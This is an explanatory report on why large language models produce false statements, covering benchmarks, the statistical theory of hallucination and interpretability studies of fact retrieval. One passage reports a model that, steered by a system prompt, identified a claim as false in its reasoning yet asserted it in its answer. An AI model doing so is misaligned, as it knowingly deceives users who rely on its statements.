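# Why large language models produce false statements, and how researchers find out

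## What a false output is and how a language model comes to write one

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use this ability to answer questions. Many of their answers are right, but some are false, and the false ones usually read as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call a false answer of this kind a hallucination.

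*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three popular chatbots were asked what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as a common meaning, Claude produced the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek produced "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a request for context.

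### What counts as a hallucination

In this report, a hallucination is a fluent but false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations in nearly the same way, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Both definitions concern only the output, so a statement counts as a hallucination whether the model lacked the right answer or contained it but didn't use it. The term does not imply perception or experience here, and some researchers prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication" to avoid that suggestion.

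People also use the word "hallucination" for output that contradicts a document in the prompt. For example, a user pastes in a contract with a notice period of 60 days, and the model's summary gives 30. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, calls this "input hallucination" and applies the term to misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier user messages. The right answer was in the prompt, so a gap in the model's training text cannot explain the error. Input hallucinations can become rarer while errors from memory become more common. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs less often than earlier models did, but gave more wrong answers than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to factual questions from memory.

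A model may also make errors of reasoning, such as stating two prices correctly and then adding them up wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute counting errors to a model representing the pattern poorly, whereas an arbitrary fact such as a birthday has no pattern to represent. A model may also write a falsehood because its prompt steers it towards one. When a system prompt steered Mythos 5.1 towards claims such as a faked moon landing, Anthropic found that the model identified the claim as false in its written reasoning but asserted it anyway in its output.

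The main subject here is false answers from memory. The model is given a question without a document or search tool, so it can draw only on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

### From a question to a date

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the computation at the word "born" can draw on a name that came earlier. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the result at each position separately. The numbers the layers compute are called the model's activations.

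After the last layer, the model has a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold a hundred thousand entries or more. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, and the probabilities sum to one. No token stands for "no answer", so the model can abstain only by producing a string of tokens, such as "I don't know", in place of other possible strings.

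A separate rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has made them more or less even. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again on the longer text.

Elin Marwick is an invented potter whose birthday, March 14, appears on a single parish web page. The table gives invented probabilities for how a model would continue the prompt "Elin Marwick was born on". One column is for a model that learned the birthday, and the other is for a model that did not.

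| Invented probabilities | Birthday learned | Birthday not learned |
|---|---|---|
| Next token is some month | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Likeliest month | March, 0.91 | August, 0.09 |
| Likeliest day after that month | 14, 0.93 | 12, 0.04 |
| That full date (the product) | March 14, 0.85 | August 12, 0.004 |

The top row shows why the model writes a date at all. In biographies, a date nearly always follows the words "was born on", and the model has learned this pattern from many people other than Elin Marwick. Greedy choice therefore prints a date in both cases, "March 14" with a probability of 0.85 and "August 12" with a probability of 0.004. The printed text omits these probabilities, so a reader cannot tell which date the model gave the higher one.

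With sampling, the model that never learned the birthday would give a different date on almost every run. OpenAI reports that when a widely used chatbot was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of OpenAI's own researchers, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three answers are too few to show the distribution they were sampled from, but they are consistent with a flat one.

### What the two stages of training do

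The parameters that produce those probabilities are set during pretraining. At each position in a vast body of text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The text gives the model examples of fluent language but, as OpenAI points out, no labels marking statements as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may not respond to a question with an answer.

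Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, according to earlier measurements that Kalai and colleagues cite. Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the statements to which a model gives a probability of 70% are true. A calibrated model can still often be wrong. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays for each of a thousand obscure people. It is perfectly calibrated, but when it gives a date, it is wrong 364 times in 365. A calibrated model avoids this error only if it also puts substantial probability on abstaining.

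One job of post-training, which covers all training after the base model is made, is to teach the model to respond to questions as an assistant would. Developers train the base model on example dialogues, then reward the outputs that human raters or automatic graders prefer. For the resulting instruction-tuned model, "I don't know" becomes a plausible response.

The start of a reply often determines whether the model answers or abstains. Asked "When was Elin Marwick born?", the tuned model might assign a probability of 0.35 to "I", the opening of "I don't know", and 0.60 to the first piece of her name (these figures are also invented). Greedy decoding selects the name. Once the text reads "Elin Marwick was born on", the right-hand column of the table applies again, and a date follows. Under sampling, the same model would abstain in roughly a third of runs. Post-training can therefore prevent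 a false date by raising the probability of "I" at that early point, provided it does so only for birthdays the model hasn't learned.

Many current models also write a long chain of thought before the final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that teaches its models to try different strategies in this text and to recognise mistakes. The extra text may expose a weak guess, but the model still generates each token of the chain of thought by the procedure above.

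### How researchers count false answers

A closed-book test asks a model factual questions with search turned off. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or abstained. SimpleQA, a widely used test of this type, has 4,326 questions, one of which asks for the years when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI published the full breakdown of these grades for two of its smaller models. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

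| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct minus incorrect | −4 | −51 |
| Incorrect, as a share of all responses that were not correct | 33% | 99% |

The o4-mini model is slightly ahead on accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, but its error rate is almost three times as high as the other model's. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 99 and the other model attempted 48. The 51 additional attempts brought a net gain of 2 right answers and 49 wrong ones. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, and the argument that scoring rewards guessing starts from this result.

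The bottom row of the table is often called the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, uses that definition for its closed-book test AA-Omniscience. The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a model that has learned very little can still score very well if it abstains on the questions it can't answer correctly. In one listing by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

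### Error rates in late 2026

Anthropic's card, dated September 1, 2026, gives a closed-book result for Mythos 5.1, one of the strongest current models. Anthropic ran it without web search or a knowledge base on the public part of AA-Omniscience, which spans 41 topics. The net score, correct minus incorrect, was 0.57. Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions must add up to 100%, so at most 21.5% of all questions got wrong answers. The true figure is probably lower. If the 67% accuracy that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5.1 also held in Anthropic's run, about 10% of questions got wrong answers and about 23% got abstentions. This estimate is rough because the two runs differed in their questions and settings.

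According to the same card, Mythos 5.1, the newer and more capable model, abstained less often on this test than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was tested on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions, again without search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's results, lists 60.1% of its answers as correct and 12.9% as unsure, which leaves 27% wrong.

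OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published two days after Anthropic's, reports a different kind of test. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they provoke hallucinations, and it warns that the absolute error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. These rates can't be compared with those from closed-book tests.

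The available closed-book figures for Google's models come from outside the company. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, relayed a benchmark claim on November 3 that Carbon is the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. But Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's measure, at 4% against Carbon's 11%. Both rates are percentages of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Of every 100 such questions, Argon answered about 4 wrongly and abstained on the other 96 or so, so its error rate over all questions must be lower than 4%.

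False answers are still not rare in general, because the rate depends heavily on the task. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test built on three-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Long answers contain many claims, any of which can be false. Search helped most with invented references. On the research questions, it cut those from 38.6% to 7%, while claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

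### Four explanations, and who can test them

Researchers offer four main explanations for a false answer from memory, and Elin Marwick's birthday can illustrate each.

- Some facts follow no pattern and turn up so rarely in the training text that a model cannot learn them reliably, so it fills the gap with a plausible date.
- The model has stored March 14, but a stronger association, perhaps with a more famous Marwick, pushes another date ahead of it.
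- An internal check that normally leads to "I don't know" misfires, for example because the name is familiar although the birthday is missing.
- Post-training and the tests by which developers compare models give credit for a lucky guess and none for an abstention, so the model comes out of training inclined to guess.

They are not exclusive, and different false answers may well have different causes. How far anyone can tell them apart depends on access to the model:

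- A closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, is reachable only through its developer's service, so outsiders work mainly from its outputs.
- An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, which opens its activations to study.
- A fully open model comes with its training text and intermediate versions as well, so that researchers can look up how often a birthday occurred in the text and when the model learned it.

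## The view that some facts cannot be learned from text

According to the statistical account of hallucination, a language model will sometimes write false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. For example, the text may include some people's birthdays but not others', and the missing dates cannot be worked out from the known ones. A model that imitates this text well will write dates for both groups, so some of them will be false.

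Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave this account its first mathematical form. They distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. It is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it in training. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The probabilities that let a phone keyboard usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" will nearly always produce a false statement if a program uses them to write whole sentences of this kind, since very few of the meals it could describe took place.

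### Estimating what the text leaves out

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often facts missing from a text would come up in more text of the same kind, even though nobody can count those facts. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose someone draws 1,000 statements at random from everything people write about birthdays. Einstein's birthday turns up many times, while 200 of the statements are about people who turn up only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new. The reasoning is to set aside each of the 1,000 statements in turn and check whether the other 999 include the same person. They don't for the 200 statements about people who appear only once, which are 20% of the sample.

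The missing mass is the chance that the next draw is new. The 20% estimate of it is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and Vempala call this the monofact rate. For any distribution, the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of draws.

The argument then needs calibration, in a sense that applies to whole facts rather than to tokens. Take all the facts that a model writes with some probability *z*. If the model is calibrated, their average probability in real text is also *z*. Such a model has to write new facts about as often as real text does, so it gives them a total probability close to the missing mass. It has no way of telling which of the new statements are true, and far more of them are false. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and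 Vempala show:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√*n*

For lunches or birthdays across a large population, the last two terms can be small, which leaves the singleton rate and the miscalibration. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate about half of the lunches it writes about.

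In this first version, the model writes without a prompt, and the theorem does not account for "I don't know" as an answer. Kalai and Vempala later worked with two colleagues on a more general proof that covers both prompts and "I don't know" answers.

### From writing an answer to judging one

The proof by Kalai and colleagues begins by turning any language model into a classifier, which labels a text valid if the model's probability of writing it is above a cutoff. If this classifier often fails to tell valid texts from errors, a calibrated model must often write errors.

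The theorem uses these quantities:

- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* is the set of plausible errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each.
- *p* is the distribution that the training text comes from. It gives errors a probability of zero.
- *p̂* is the model's own distribution, and err is the total probability that it gives to *E*, which is the chance that the model writes an error.
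- err_iiv is the judge's error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test items come from *p*, and half are errors picked evenly from *E*. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|.
- δ is the calibration gap. If *T* is the set of texts that the judge accepts, then δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, the difference between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

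Theorem 1 then holds for any model and any error-free training distribution:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The proof covers the mistakes the judge can make. One is accepting an error, which adds 1/(2|*E*|) to err_iiv because the error is one of |*E*| equally likely items in half of the test. The judge accepts an error only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the same error adds more than twice as much to err.

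Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up a share *b* of the training distribution. These rejections add *b*/2 to err_iiv. A model with a calibration gap of δ must give rejected texts a total probability of at least *b* − δ. The valid ones account for at most 1/|*E*| each, and so at most |*V*|/|*E*| together. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the probability of the accepted errors gives the theorem.

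Elin Marwick's birthday is a small example. Suppose the possible texts are the 365 dates, one valid and 364 false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including March 14. It is right about all the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

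A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes an error, and Theorem 1 accounts for this through δ. For this model, "I don't know" is the only text that the judge accepts. It makes up all of the model's output and none of a training text that always gives the date, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Theorem 1 therefore permits a model that makes no false statements, but such a model can't be calibrated where the judge does badly.

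Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text. If the probability of every accepted text is multiplied by a factor *s*, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 has exactly the size δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller *s* would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

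Measurements of real models fit this, though only indirectly. OpenAI's preprint of the paper reprints calibration charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Each question had four possible answers, so the charts measure a related kind of calibration rather than δ.

### How strong the bound is for birthdays

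Theorem 3 applies the general result to arbitrary facts. For each question *c*, nature picks one correct answer at random, independently of all the others. A training example either gives that answer or abstains. If *N* is the number of training examples, sr is the singleton rate (leaving out abstentions) and *E_c* is the set of wrong answers to question *c*, then with a probability of at least 99%:

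err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a rule of thumb. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The rule leaves out the correction terms, whose size depends heavily on *N*, which here is the number of birthday statements rather than words or pages. The table gives their values for 364 wrong dates and a perfectly calibrated model.

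| | *N* = 1 million | *N* = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | 11.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Lowest possible error rate, if δ = 0 | 7.7% | 18.0% |

With a million statements, the guarantee is well under half of the rule of thumb. It falls below zero with fewer than about 330,000 statements and comes close to 20% with a hundred million. Any calibration gap is subtracted from the bottom row, so at *N* = 100 million the theorem does not rule out a model with a δ of 0.18 making no errors.

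The theorem also shows that some calibrated learning method has an error rate of at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√*N*, which is 21.2% for a million statements and 20.1% for a hundred million. The term sr/365 is the share of lucky guesses. For large *N*, this upper bound is close to the lower bound, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated learner can achieve.

Singletons matter here as evidence of how many people the text never mentions. An ideal learner would make errors only about those people. Theorem 3 allows a model to learn a singleton, such as Elin Marwick's birthday, which appears on only one parish page. Whether a real network retains a date that appeared once in its training text is a separate question.

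Adding abstentions to the training text does not remove the problem either. A pretrained model could avoid the errors by answering "I don't know" about everyone missing from the text, but it would then give that answer more often than it appears in the text it was meant to predict, and the difference would count towards δ.

### Capitals and letters

Country capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, since no rule yields the capital of Australia. But training text repeats each capital many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is about zero, and so is the lower bound on errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong. This agrees with the theory but isn't a strong test of it, because a lower bound of zero is also compatible with many errors.

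Models can also miscount letters because they receive words as tokens rather than single letters. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten separate trials, it answered 2 or 3. The right answer, 1, follows from the spelling, so no fact was missing. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

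Theorem 1 covers such cases too, because the proof doesn't depend on why the judge fails. Kalai and colleagues define opt as the lowest error rate among all the judges that a given family of models can supply. Every model in the family has an error rate of at least 2 × opt, less the same two corrections. Their example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two words before it. It has to complete two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, that both break off after "completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model's prediction can't use the pronoun at the start of the sentence, so it is wrong at least half the time. More training text would not fix this, though it is the only thing that would fix errors about birthdays.

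### Tests with controlled training data

Testing the bound properly requires a known singleton rate, so researchers have built their own training sets. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a film record with six items: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate from near zero to 100% by repeating some records more than others. They trained each model on 10,000 records, had it generate 10,000 more, and counted any that did not match a real record as a hallucination.

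The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%, as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. The slope of one half is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. However, a bigram model uses only the previous item to predict the next, so it can join the start of one record to the end of another that shares a director. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less, so some of the errors probably came from a poor model rather than from missing facts.

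They then held the singleton rate fixed and changed the calibration. In training sets of 5,000 records, they counted selected records one extra time. Repeating 312 records this way, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where singletons were common. Repeating every record removed the effect, because the relative frequencies were then the same as before. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated records, so it produces those more often and produces fewer uncertain combinations.

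Tests on small transformers gave less consistent results. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four of them on invented biographies. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, but it would have kept improving without the repetition. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The GPT-2 results are more relevant here because GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, like most current chatbots.

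These experiments measured hallucination rates in text the models generated freely, not in answers to questions. A model that writes mostly about people who appear often in its training data will score better, but it may be just as likely to make false statements when someone asks about Elin Marwick. Miao and Kearns warn that repeated facts may be overrepresented in a model's output. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the experiments tested, reviewed the paper.

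Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied the same missing mass as a possible source of discoveries. Statements that are absent from the training text include undiscovered truths, so a model that only repeated statements from its text could discover nothing. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training examples came from a database snapshot of November 2024, and the test materials first appeared in the snapshot of September 2025. In a second task, the models proposed single edits to DNA sequences.

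In both tasks, training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries. The effect remained when Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the variety of the data by always drawing 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 chemical systems. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same snapshot as its training data, more singletons led to more discoveries and more hallucinations. When they trained the model on the same examples three or five times, its calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and the singleton rate was no longer linked to discovery. This is expected, because both bounds depend on calibration.

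This study defines two terms more loosely than the theory does. A singleton here is a set of chemical elements that occurs once, and several materials can share one set. A discovery is an exact match with a recorded material, so a formula that meets the request but isn't in the database counts as a failure. Some of the hallucinations may therefore be sound proposals.

### How far the assumptions hold

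Kalai and Vempala's original theory assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since true statements are rare, a new one has almost no chance of being true. Uzunoglu and colleagues had to change this assumption to allow for discovery. They add a "frontier" of candidate statements that the data make more plausible. If a frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each falsehood. If the chance is one in ten, it makes one discovery for every nine falsehoods. A guessed birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right, so the original theory holds almost unchanged for birthdays, but it needs correcting for facts that follow some pattern.

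Kalai and Vempala allow for this in a relaxed form of their theorem, which lets some unseen statements be up to *r* times as likely as the average but multiplies an error term by *r*. They also concede that if many people eat the same lunch at the same place every day, a model may learn the habit and hallucinate less. When habits are strong, *r* becomes so large that the bound no longer implies any errors.

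Another objection is that real documents differ from the ones in the theory. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that documents are drawn independently and that the world doesn't change. A real web page may list fifty birthdays, copy them from another page and be out of date. They reply that the one-fact limit only simplifies the notation, and that errors which arise under ideal conditions should also arise under worse ones. This reply is convincing where real conditions make learning harder, as when the training text contains mistakes. It is less convincing where documents connect facts that the theory treats as independent, because those connections can help a model infer facts it hasn't read.

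The calibration assumption matters most for chatbots, because post-training changes a model's probabilities. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could stop hallucinating by giving up calibration. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that unseen ones are equally likely to be true. They then define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes a statement absent from its training text. If there are at most *K* true statements and |*U*| unseen ones, then for any ε between *K*/|*U*| and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

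hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(ε|*U*|))

If *K* is a thousandth of |*U*| and ε is 5%, at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. Because the formula does not include calibration, miscalibration can reduce hallucination only by making a model write fewer new statements, such as when it repeats familiar ones or uses a stock "I don't know" that is already in its training text.

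This follows quite directly from the assumption that nearly all unseen statements are false and that the true ones can't be distinguished from the false ones. Das and Srivastava's experiment tests it only loosely. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rose together. But their judges decided only whether each output could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

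### Two different claims of inevitability

Kalai and Vempala reject the idea that no language model can avoid hallucination, although their paper's title can give that impression. OpenAI's preprint gives a simple counterexample. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and colleagues separately attribute their persistence after post-training to the way tests are scored.

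Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a different kind of claim, based on a diagonal argument from computability theory. In its simplest form, one lists the computable models and defines the correct answers so that they differ from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, however much text it was trained on. The argument does not involve singletons or calibration, and it does not show how often a model errs on questions that people actually ask.

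Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that no model can be right on all of infinitely many inputs. But they prove that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, even in the worst case. They argue that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

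Their proof shows that such data and such an algorithm exist, but not that anyone could obtain them. The proof is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which also falls as the missing mass shrinks. Kalai and Vempala also give a reason to doubt that more text will be enough. In many long-tailed distributions, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the sample is.

### Invented references

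Invented references to books and articles are the hardest errors for the statistical account to explain. Authors, publishers, libraries and indexes all list the same titles, so Kalai and Vempala expect few titles to be singletons, and the bound requires few errors. Yet when Kalai and Vempala wrote, invented references were among the best-known failures of language models. They mention lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting made-up cases.

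They answer that a lower bound allows for errors above it. They suggest that a model may have too little capacity, since its parameters must store much besides titles. Kalai and colleagues likewise suspect a poor model, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles drawn from the same training text. These explanations are consistent with the theorem, but they also limit what it can explain. When a model invents a reference in place of a title that its training text repeated many times, the missing mass is not the cause. The cause must be in how the network stored the title or in its failure to retrieve it.

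## The view that the fact is stored but a stronger association wins

A model may have stored the right answer and still write a wrong one, because some words in the prompt are more strongly associated with the wrong one. This could explain invented references, which the statistical account explains least well. The explanation only works if the network stores and retrieves facts in separate steps. Researchers first looked for those steps in GPT-2, an early open-weight model.

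### How a transformer retrieves a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". To find out which activations this answer depends on, they used activation patching, which compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

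1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation, at each token and each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact, but the model has lost information about which building it concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
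3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. Later layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the answer needs.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the fact passes through the network. The score at each point is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = p(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

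Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The model can't combine the whole name before that token, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Restoring only the MLP's contribution there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, attention mattered more.

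From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers work like a lookup table. The input is a pattern of activations that represents the subject, and the output is a pattern that represents its properties. Attention in higher layers then copies the relevant properties to the end of the prompt.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described the pathway in more detail. For the prompt "Elin Marwick was born on", early and middle layers first add what the model has stored about her to the representation at "Marwick", perhaps that she is a potter and that her birthday is March 14. Information about the relation, "was born on", passes to the last position, where attention then extracts the matching property, the date.

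### Whether patching shows where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues tested the lookup-table idea by editing individual entries. They treated one of the MLP's weight matrices, *W*, as a memory that turns a key *k* (the subject) into a value *v* (its properties), so that *Wk* ≈ *v*. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they took the key from the model's activations at the end of the name and searched for a value that made the model answer "Paris". They then changed *W* to link the two while affecting other entries as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards.

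In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) objected that the layer where patching has the largest effect is not necessarily the best layer to edit. Patching finds activations that carry a fact while the model processes a prompt. Editing changes weights, and changing them in a different layer may produce the new answer just as well. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

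Later work has kept the method without settling this objection. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts through a two-layer toy model, found that the first MLP mattered more, and chose that layer for its edits. That choice relies on the assumption that Hase and colleagues questioned. Naseem's 2026 survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, still describes activation patching as the gold standard for causal attribution and places factual knowledge mainly in the MLPs. But the location seems to vary between model designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, while in Qwen, a family of open-weight models, the associations are concentrated more in attention.

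The uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone who wants to correct a fact by editing weights, but less for explaining false answers, because the competition view only needs the model to bring up several candidate answers at one stage and select one at a later stage, whichever layers are involved.

### Failures of enrichment and extraction

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined which stage fails when a model gets a fact wrong. They drew on about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", and tested three open-weight models of 6 to 7 billion parameters.

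Yu and colleagues used the logit lens to see what an intermediate layer contributes. This technique feeds activations from the middle of the network directly into the model's final scoring step to rank all tokens. They applied it to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. If the right answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they treated enrichment as successful and classified the error as a failure of extraction. Otherwise, they classified it as a failure of enrichment.

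| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors classified as enrichment failures | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors classified as extraction failures | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Extraction failures fit the competition view because the subject often had a stronger association with the wrong answer than with the right one. Enrichment failures instead tended to involve little-known subjects, and the answers were often nonsensical.

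Activation patching gave some support to the distinction between enrichment and extraction failures. Yu and colleagues started from a wrong answer, added noise to the subject until the model leaned towards the right answer, and exchanged single activations between the two runs. The activations that contributed most to enrichment failures were mainly in lower-layer MLPs. Yu and colleagues attribute extraction failures to upper-layer attention.

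The percentages are less reliable, because the 1% cutoff is generous. Llama-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the right answer only has to rank in the top 320. For Elin Marwick, "March" might rank that high just because the model has represented her as a person, and March is a plausible birth month for any person. The test would then classify the error as an extraction failure even though the model had never stored her birthday. The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J had so many enrichment failures because it lacked general knowledge, yet it answered a slightly larger share of its prompts correctly than Pythia did.

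### Tracing a false answer to words in the prompt

If a stronger association wins, it should be possible to find the words that trigger it. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, developed a method for this. Their unit is the subsequence, a set of tokens that occur in a given order but may have other tokens between them. The association between a trigger *s* in the prompt and an answer *o* in the output is:

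Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [ P(*o* in the output, given *s* in the prompt) / P(*o* in the output) ]

Suppose an answer appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of outputs to prompts that contain the trigger. Its association with the trigger is log 20, or about 3. If the triggers in a prompt act independently, the log-probability of an answer is its baseline log-probability plus the sum of these associations. If two answers are equally common overall, the one with the larger sum is more probable.

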